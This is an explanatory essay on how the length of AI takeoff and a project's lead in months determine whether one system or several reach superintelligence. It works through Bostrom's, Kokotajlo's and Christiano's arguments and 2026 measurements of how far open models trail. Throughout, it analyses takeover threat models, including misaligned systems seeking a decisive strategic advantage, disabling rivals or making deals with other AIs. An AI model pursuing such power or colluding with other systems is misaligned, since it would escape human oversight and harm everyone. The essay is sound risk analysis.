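# How the length of the passage to superintelligence affects whether one system or many get there, and what that means for misalignment risk

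## The interval, the lead and what counts as one winner

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, and much of the writing about it concerns how long the passage from roughly human-level AI would take, and whether one developer would get there alone or several at about the same time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a faster passage makes a single winner more likely. This matters for safety because an AI system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. A misaligned system without rivals would have nobody to stop it, while rivals might resist it or become its allies.

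### The interval

The passage begins with early transformative AI, the first AI, at roughly human level, that can change the economy and research on the scale of an industrial revolution. It ends with superintelligence, and the time between the two is the interval. Most writers call the passage "takeoff" and the length of the interval "takeoff speed", so a short interval is a fast takeoff. A commenter on *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes nearly the same period, from the first AI "capable of being transformatively useful" to the first broadly superhuman one.

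The interval is usually measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, and both are poorly defined. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls them "very slippery". The end point varies considerably between authors. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects rival definitions and reports that Bostrom's threshold is an intellect vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that works perhaps ten times faster. (The experts may use only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could win by first building a superintelligence and handing it the problem.) Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff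 speeds* instead measures the time from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them, and treats the step from there to superintelligence as a separate question. Two forecasters who expect the same events can therefore give intervals of one year and five years.

Definitions of takeoff speed also use different units. Bostrom uses clock time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. An interval of eighteen months, which many people today would call alarmingly fast, therefore counts as moderate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. Even in a slow takeoff, then, the economy would grow by an average of about 19% a year over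 those four years, several times faster than it does now.

The word "slow" also causes confusion, which is the LessWrong post's complaint. People hear it as "a long time from now", but a gradual takeoff may well begin sooner than a fast one, because AI starts to speed up AI research early. The interval is how long the passage takes, whenever it starts. A short one could start in 2027 or in 2060.

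### The lead, and what it might buy

A project's lead is the time the second-placed project needs to reach what the first can do now. Suppose one firm, Alder, builds early transformative AI on 1 January and another, Birch, matches it on 1 May. Alder's lead is four months. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, two philosophers who have modelled this kind of race, call the lead "lag" and measure it from the start of the first system's takeoff to the start of the second's. In their simplest model, they treat it as a single number.

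How big a gap in ability a four-month lead represents depends on the pace of progress. The gap is very small when progress is slow, but at the steepest part of a short interval it might be most of the distance to superintelligence. The lead can also change. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods to others through publication, imitation, sale, staff moves or theft, can shorten Alder's lead over Birch. Alder can lengthen it if its AI does research that Birch's cannot yet do.

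To rule, Alder would need a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (as given in *Superintelligence 7*, Grace 2014, from an online reading group on his book). The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to circumstances, since weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 would not be enough today. The entry also says that an actor may have to be safe from every existing or future attack to dominate the world, which could be much harder than threatening to destroy it. So a misaligned system might do catastrophic harm even in a world where no one can gain a decisive strategic advantage.

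A country with a decisive advantage may not use it. The usual example is the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons. One commenter under Grace's post thought the US could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its stock. Another thought this unlikely, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. In either case, the US did not try. It proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused because it expected to lose every vote.

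Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that an AI would not show the same restraint, because many of the things that hold humans back do not apply to artificial systems. People, for instance, will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine that cares only about the expected size of the prize might take the bet at slightly better odds.

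If an actor uses its advantage in this way, the result may be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligence that nobody can thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

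The passage is unipolar if one actor or system reaches superintelligence so far ahead of the others that none can check it. It is multipolar if several reach it close enough together that none dominates.

### One of what?

"One winner" is ambiguous until we specify what we are counting. Suppose the firms Alder and Birch are in the same country. Alder runs 300,000 copies of its system, Birch runs 200,000 of its own, and both let customers use the copies.

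| What one counts | Total for Alder and Birch |
| --- | --- |
| Developers | 2 |
| States | 1 |
| Running copies | 500,000 |
| Distinct sets of goals | Somewhere between 1 and 500,000 |

People usually count developers, which works well enough for a race between companies but is a poor guide to who is in charge. As Grace points out, the group that builds a system may be much smaller or larger than the group that decides what it does. Competition also happens within firms. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if Western governments merged their side's rival projects into one, and notes that teams within the merged project could still race each other.

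Alder and Birch count as one winner if we count by state. That count is right if the government can command both firms, for example by nationalising them, but misleading if it can't. To a rival country, it may hardly matter whether the firms get on.

The number of running copies is a poor guide to the number of agents. Engineers can copy a digital system exactly, including its memories, so Genewein and colleagues write that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They leave open what a society of such systems would look like. It might be a vast collective of near-identical members that pool everything they learn, or a market of very different specialists competing with each other. Both could have the same number of copies, but the collective would be more or less a single agent, while the market would contain a great many.

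Copies of one system can end up serving different goals. Grace imagines an AI whose instances together outperform the rest of humanity but which has no strategic advantage because different parties control the instances. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way. Barnett builds on a similar idea in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, which separates concentration of development (who makes the best models), service provision (who hosts them) and control (who directs what they do). For example, two firms could develop the best models while a billion users direct them. He argues that the fear of all the world's powerful AIs merging into one misaligned agent depends on control being concentrated, and that having few developers or few hosts does not by itself make such a merger likely.

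A commenter replied that the three form a chain of dependence, so whoever owns the models and the computers can cut everyone else off, and would do so during takeoff. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon, which owns the servers it rents out but cannot take them for its own use without losing the revenue it depends on. He conceded that observers might misjudge this and find out late that a single party, perhaps a government, had held control all along.

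The Amazon comparison doesn't answer the commenter's point, because Amazon needs its customers and a firm about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might not. Neither of them dwells on the possibility that the system has underlying goals, acquired in training, beneath the customers' instructions. If those goals are misaligned, 300,000 copies with 300,000 different employers could still pursue the same ones.

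Conversely, systems from different developers can fail together. If Alder and Birch train their systems in the same way, the same flaw may appear in both. This is correlated failure, in which several systems are misaligned for the same reason. They are still separate agents, and two systems that each learned to seek power for themselves would have strong reason to fight over it. For misalignment, then, the number of distinct sets of goals matters most. It is also the hardest number for an outsider to check, whereas the number of firms can be counted from news reports.

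### The path and the end state

A multipolar passage may still end with one dominant power. Alder's and Birch's systems might reach superintelligence within weeks of each other, then fight a war that one of them wins, or they might merge. Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), distinguishes futures with one ultimate AI from those with many of roughly equal strength. He mentions the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading American system may end up in a coalition with its Chinese rival. Such a coalition would include two developers' systems, but everyone else would face a single power.

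A single winner could also emerge peacefully, by agreement. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book allows for a treaty among superintelligent powers that want to avoid wars and arms races. It also allows for a second technological transition, large enough to give one power the decisive advantage that none had before. Either could happen long after the interval has ended, so the number of powers could be very different in the fiftieth year of superintelligence than in the first.

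Conversely, Alder might reach superintelligence alone, hold the advantage and choose not to dominate. It could sell access to Birch or to anyone who pays, as firms ordinarily do with a new product. It could also take control but leave most of life as it was, since a singleton, on Bostrom's definition, can contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal state does. A unipolar race may or may not lead to the kind of order called a singleton, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

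### The chain

In these terms, the argument that starts from the length of the interval consists of four claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

With the same lead, a shorter interval leaves a wider gap in ability between leader and follower. If Alder leads by four months and the interval lasts three years, Birch is 32 months into its 36-month passage when Alder reaches superintelligence. If the interval lasts three months, Alder reaches superintelligence a month before Birch has even early transformative AI. This calculation holds the lead fixed, but diffusion or AI-driven research could change it in either direction.

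A wide enough gap gives the leader dominance only if Alder's superintelligence can use its intelligence to gain control of people, weapons and factories before anyone intervenes. Birch might find a defence that takes fewer resources than the attack. The government of the country where both firms are based might take over, or a foreign government might strike first.

Dominance leaves one survivor. Here the question is what Alder, or Alder's system, wants. It may shut Birch down, buy it or ignore it.

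The number of surviving systems affects how far an alignment failure spreads. Bostrom made the case against a single power in 2005, writing of a singleton that goes bad: "All the eggs are in one basket." If one state among many ruins itself, other states can overtake or invade it, and its people can leave. None of these remedies works under a bad singleton. If Alder's misaligned system is the only superintelligence, its failure affects the whole world. If Birch's system also exists, the outcome depends on whether it has the same flaw, and on whether it tries to stop Alder's system or makes a deal with it.

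## How a head start in months becomes a gap in capability

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project or several will make the passage to superintelligence, and begins by comparing its length with the leading project's head start. If the passage takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will ever be far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. For anything in between, he thinks either outcome could easily happen.

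A passage of three months is fast only if the competitors are more than three months apart, so the argument depends on how long the lead is. Bostrom takes his figures for the lead from the Cold War.

### Six races

The years below are the ones Bostrom gives, and the gaps are his rough estimates.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
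| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. Such leads are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so the history supports his argument that a fast takeoff favors one system and a slow one favors many. It also fits his uncertainty about takeoffs of intermediate length. If takeoff lasted a year, the leader would finish before the follower started in three of the six races (the two bombs and the multiple warheads), but not in the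 other three.

Six races are a small sample, and the gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but it did not test a true fusion bomb, one that gets most of its power from fusion, until 1955. Bostrom's 36-month gap is measured to the later test, and measuring to the earlier one would cut it to about nine months. All six technologies also needed heavy industry, so even a follower who knew exactly what to build needed time to build it.

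Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be closer to AI because nobody needs a new factory to use them. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics discovered two of its most important ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret. A lead of several years is therefore possible even in a field that needs little equipment, as long as the leader can keep its work secret.

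He also doubts that leads will shrink to nothing. Some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. Adding competitors narrows the expected gap between first and second, but very slowly if finishing times follow a bell curve, and most such races have only a handful of serious competitors.

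### The last stretch

Even if several projects go through the passage at the same time, one may come out far ahead. Bostrom compares two projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some way behind the other. When the leader reaches the top and starts down the far side, the gap grows quickly because the other is still climbing.

In his worked example, the passage takes twelve months and the leader is six months ahead. A system takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, then three more to reach superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of Grace's reading group, describes the crossover point as the level where most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself. If Alder is the leader and Birch the follower, the dates are as follows.

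| Month | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Human level | Six months short of human level |
| 6 | Three months short of crossover | Human level |
| 9 | Crossover | Six months short of crossover |
| 12 | Superintelligence | Three months short of crossover |
| 15 | | Crossover |
| 18 | | Superintelligence |

Although both firms are in the passage from month 6 to month 12, Birch is still three months short of the crossover point when Alder reaches superintelligence. Bostrom thinks this lead would give Alder a decisive strategic advantage and the opportunity to make it permanent by disabling Birch.

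Birch is so far behind because Alder's six-month lead is longer than the three-month final phase, and the length of the whole passage makes no difference. If the first phase took 33 months instead of nine, so that the whole passage took three years, Alder would still finish three months before Birch reached crossover. If the passage took one year, as before, but Alder reached crossover at month 3, the final phase would last nine months, and Birch would be three months into its own final phase when Alder finished. Birch is therefore further behind in the three-year passage than in this one-year passage. A forecast of the whole interval is a poor guide to the outcome unless it also includes the length of the final phase.

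The early phase matters less partly because, as Grace points out, most of the improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world. If outside research is improving Alder's system quickly, it's probably improving Birch's quickly too.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a passage in which progress is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, and then becomes abrupt. It suggests discussing separately what the world looks like before the abrupt part and how fast that part is. Davidson also expects progress to speed up toward the end. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects AI to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. If that last step took the full year, a rival four months behind would be eight months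 into it when the leader finished, but if it took two months, the rival would still be two months away from starting it.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the last stretch will be steep. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he objects to Bostrom's picture of a single project whose system takes off by itself. He argues that software improves because hardware gets cheaper, libraries grow and programmers learn more tricks. Grace quotes his remark that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of architecture make a huge difference, compared with other reasonable choices. If most progress is like this, no project reaches superintelligence long before the others. Hanson also thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too slow. But he could still be right about how progress happens, since even very fast progress can consist of many small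 gains spread across many firms.

### From months to multiples

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months for both developers, and that Birch is *L* months behind. At month *t*, Alder's capability is some starting value times 2^(t/d). Birch is where Alder was *L* months ago, so its capability is the same starting value times 2^((t−L)/d). When we divide one by the other, the starting value and the date cancel:

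ratio of Alder's capability to Birch's = 2^(L/d)

The ratio depends only on *L/d*, which is the number of doublings that fit into the lead.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

With a four-month lead, Alder is about a quarter more capable than Birch if capability doubles every year, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month.

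"Sixteen times as capable" could mean that Alder has the equivalent of sixteen times as many AI researchers, all about as good as Birch's. It could also mean that Alder's system can do things that no number of copies of Birch's could do, which would be much more worrying for Birch. The formula doesn't distinguish between these.

If the doubling time is shrinking, the ratio depends on how many doublings Alder completed in the most recent *L* months. In Bostrom's toy model of takeoff, a system's power doubles every 18 months until the crossover point, after which the system's work on itself speeds up its growth. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after crossover the system is a thousand times as powerful as it was then.

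If a rival, Birch, is six months behind Alder in the same model, Alder is 1.26 times as capable as Birch when Alder reaches crossover and 2.3 times as capable a year later. About six months after that, when Alder has grown a thousandfold, it is roughly 260 times as capable. The lead stays at six months, but most of the capability gap opens in the final month. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and it can't hold all the way to month 18, when it makes the system's capability infinite.

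These calculations all assume that Birch stays the same number of months behind as progress speeds up. The same assumption turned out to be the weak point in the best-known argument that even a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner.

### Thirty years in three

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo tried to make the argument without assuming a steep final phase. Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw a 30% or greater chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

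He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He would give the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. No country did so, because none was ever 30 years ahead of its rivals. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, he reasons, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

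Kokotajlo's model is meant to show that, contrary to a common objection, one project can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish its innovations or hoard them, and can use everything public plus its own hoard. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 1,000 innovations a year, while Alder hoards 50 and Birch hoards 40. After three years, Alder has 30 more innovations to work with than Birch, and more than anyone else, even though it produces only a twentieth as many as the rest of the world. The gap should then widen faster, because a project with more innovations can do research more quickly.

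No country became dominant by hoarding technology during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's explanation is that England tried to keep its early technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. He thinks a whole economy is much harder to keep secret than one AI project.

His illustration has an arithmetic slip. The leading project starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months, which he says is like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. By his standard of 30 years, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

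### Ideas and clock time

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose Alder has 100 hoarded ideas and Birch has 10. If Birch gains 30 new ideas a year, it needs three years to make up the difference of 90, but if it gains 300 a year, it needs only 0.3 years, or less than four months. Faster research everywhere could therefore cut Alder's lead in time by nine-tenths even if Alder kept all its secrets.

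Kokotajlo compares two AI projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if both projects keep all their ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were providing 90% of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

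The argument about the 30-year lead therefore fails if everyone speeds up tenfold. Alder would need a lead of only three years instead of 30, but its three-year lead would shrink to 0.3 years, leaving it as far short as before. To stay three years ahead, it would need 900 hoarded ideas instead of 90. Kokotajlo writes that this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

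The ratio formula gives the same result. If the lead in months shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, *L/d* does not change, and neither does the capability ratio. A four-month lead when capability doubles every year gives a ratio of 1.26, and so does a ten-day lead when it doubles every month. Bostrom's argument works only if the leader's own research causes much of the speed-up, because research that everyone shares speeds up the followers too.

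One reader of the retraction asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". If so, being 90 ideas ahead gives Alder the same advantage however quickly Birch is catching up, but Alder would have much less time to use it if Birch is catching up quickly.

Another reader thought the core claim survived, since a gradual takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but thought his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely a takeoff is spread, the harder it is for anyone to stay far ahead.

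He still believes that a 30-year lead was enough for a decisive advantage in the industrial era, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common today. He also thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier transitions, because leaks and spying won't speed up as much as AI research does, though he's unsure whether this is enough to offset the automatic shrinking of the lead.

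The strongest claim he kept is that research may be unevenly distributed even if takeoff lasts several years. He thinks that if one corporation were making 30% of the strategically relevant progress at the start, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. The leader would get much more of its acceleration from its own research and less from progress elsewhere. He gives no calculation for the 30%, and it is hard to know how to check it.

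### Christiano on gradual takeoff

In a guest piece for Grace's reading group, Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will normally lose its lead, because it usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world and bigger groups overtake it. It will also usually want to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people can use it. In wartime, countries may share only with their allies, but he expects alliances to grow until at most a handful of factions are left.

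He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then match a team with ten trillion dollars, which he noted was still only a modest fraction of world output. A team that already spent 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same point.

He doesn't think a very fast jump in capability is likely, but he accepts Bostrom's claim that one would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. For example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them if the value of what it owned suddenly changed.

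*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that somebody will build slightly worse AI before anyone builds superintelligence, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make. That AI would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the better version would. So when Alder builds its superintelligence, Birch and others will already have systems nearly as good. The essay starts from the view that the two sides of the debate over takeoff speed mostly agree about what happens once superintelligence exists, and disagree about what happens before. Christiano later argued about the essay at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who expects a fast takeoff.

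Issawiki's tentative explanation for why Christiano expects nearly-as-good systems to keep the leader in check is that they can fight back fairly effectively and will soon reach the leader's current level, even though the leader will have moved on by then. This is plausible if few doublings fit into the lead. In the toy model above, it would be reasonable a year after the leader reaches crossover, when the ratio is 2.3, and much less so six months later. Issawiki also raises the concern that AI with general intelligence could be much better than its narrower predecessors, in which case rivals with only those predecessors would be far behind. Christiano doesn't rule this out, and he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

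Christiano's main objection to Kokotajlo's original argument was that a project that hoards its innovations earns less than one that sells them, so it can buy less computing power and falls behind rivals that reinvest their revenue. Kokotajlo replied that investors already support unprofitable AI companies for years, and gave the example of DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. But he later realized that if AI is making the whole economy grow very fast, the investors who can afford to fund the leading project one year may be relatively poor the next. However, a company may not have to choose between secrecy and revenue. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that it can sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

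The two came closest to agreement on governments. Kokotajlo's *Review* quotes Christiano as accepting that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Unlike a company, a government can tax. Kokotajlo imagined one that taxes an economy booming on publicly available AI and spends the money on a secret project. The project could use all public discoveries while publishing none of its own, and its budget would grow with the economy. A large state could perhaps come to account for 30% of the relevant research this way, but so could a rival state of about the same size.

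## How rivals catch up, and how large leads are today

Whether Birch stays four months behind Alder as progress speeds up depends on how Birch learns from Alder. Technological leads have usually eroded because rivals learned from the leader, as happened with England's early machinery. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on competition over AI, adds the example of America's dominance in semiconductors. But if AI makes research ten times as fast, rivals have to learn about ten times as fast for this to have the same effect, and some ways of learning can't speed up that much.

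### Publication, staff and proof

Publication may well keep helping rivals catch up as AI progress speeds up, because a follower with good AI can read a paper, work out which parts matter and write the code much faster than people can. Something similar already happens in computer security, where a published fix reveals the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

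However, a leader can stop publishing, and it also learns from what others publish. If both firms read the same papers, the gap closes only to the extent that Alder reveals more than it learns from others.

Staff moves don't get quicker as AI gets better at research, because a researcher who leaves Alder still has to find a job, give notice and settle in. They could also stop helping rivals altogether once AI systems do most of the work, because few people would then know how the best system was built. Even now they don't reliably help followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete, notes that researchers move towards the leaders as well as away from them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for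 purchasing power.

Once one laboratory has shown a result, the others quickly learn that it is possible and that the effort will pay off. The Epoch essay compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once somebody had done it. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on. Another is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to the LessWrong post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after the o1 preview, although it did not fully catch up.

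If Birch's AI also does research, Birch can follow up on a leader's result faster, though news of the result won't reach it any sooner. If the leader keeps the result secret, rivals have no proof that it is possible.

Some delays remain however quickly Birch learns. The Epoch essay describes a follower that understands a new model's innovations on the day of release. The follower would still need a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader would gain ground in that time. If research everywhere were ten times as fast and the run still took three months, the delay would set Birch back as much as a delay of two and a half years would now. But Alder needs training runs too, so if nobody can shorten them, it probably won't progress ten times as fast.

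### Released weights and theft

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, lets anyone with suitable hardware run it. Birch can then download the model instead of doing its own research. This channel speeds up as research does only if developers keep releasing their newest models, which is a business decision. Meta argued for open release in 2024 and has wavered since, while Baidu, a Chinese company, abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Released weights also bring a follower no further than the developer that released them, and the leading developers keep their best weights private.

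Stealing the weights could be as quick as a download. Kokotajlo doubts that spying will keep pace with research, which seems right for human spies but is less clear for hacking, which AI is getting good at. But the leader's AI can help with defence, and followers' models are weaker at attack. In July 2026, British and American government testers had several models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

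A theft that succeeded anyway could wipe out a lead of any length, provided the thief had the hardware to run what it stole. Nobody can infer how likely this is from past leads, because victims may not notice or report a theft.

### Training on a rival's answers

Birch can also put millions of questions to Alder's system and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges.

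OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month, in a memo to a US House committee. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden their origin by going through other companies' services, and suggested that its attempts to block the practice had not ended it. The White House took up the complaint in April. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in a memo that such campaigns let foreign firms sell products that appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, a security industry association.

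The laboratories making these accusations compete with the ones they accuse, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. Training on DeepSeek's reasoning model took only about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, 25 times as many. The Epoch essay tentatively estimates that distillation makes a laboratory's computing power several times more effective, which would reduce a tenfold disadvantage but not eliminate it.

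Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation matters less than this. In *GLM-5.3*, he notes that GLM-5.3 has the same underlying model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, improved it through much more training by trial and error. That training requires practice tasks and the machinery to run them, and a developer can't get either from a rival's answers. Lambert adds that American data companies now sell to Chinese laboratories, which may be buying many of the same practice tasks that American developers use.

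Distillation could keep pace with very fast research, since a better teacher model gives better answers and software can collect them around the clock. But Birch can distill only the models Alder sells access to.

### Too far behind to learn

Bostrom adds that a follower too far behind can no longer absorb the leader's advances through any channel. For example, a method for training across a million chips is of little use to a firm that has a thousand.

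Distillation shows something similar on a small scale. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A copy trained on its answers and nearly as large scored 72.6%, but a copy about 25 times smaller scored 28.9%. The parallel is loose because these copies differ in size, not in how many months behind they are.

If Bostrom is right, diffusion helps a follower keep up only while the gap is small. A lead that has stayed at four months for years could therefore start to grow in the final phase, when each month of delay means a larger gap in ability.

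### What the measurements say

Epoch AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have measured how far followers trail the leaders. UK AISI's figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. An "open" model here is one with released weights.

| Source | Follower | Leader | Measured on | Period or date | Lag in months |
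| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | US models | Many tests combined | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open models | Closed models | Many tests combined | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US models | Nine tests in five fields | April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
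| Epoch AI | Open models | Closed models | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's four-month figure uses its Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on a single scale. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It uses a generous test, counting an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores. When Epoch requires the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grows to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

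The choice of tests matters even more. V4 Pro looks about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI fixed its own list in advance, included some unpublished tests, and found a gap of eight months. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can train towards tests they have seen, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

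Hacking is the only field with some evidence that open models' lag behind closed ones is narrowing. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks, and one almost seven months older on simulated attacks that take many steps. The institute treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3 may mean that the gap has widened again, or only that Epoch uses different tests.

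Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the best American models vary widely with the measure used. When it came out in July 2026, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that it had beaten those models at building web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found that it never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 estimated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index weighted towards everyday usefulness and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

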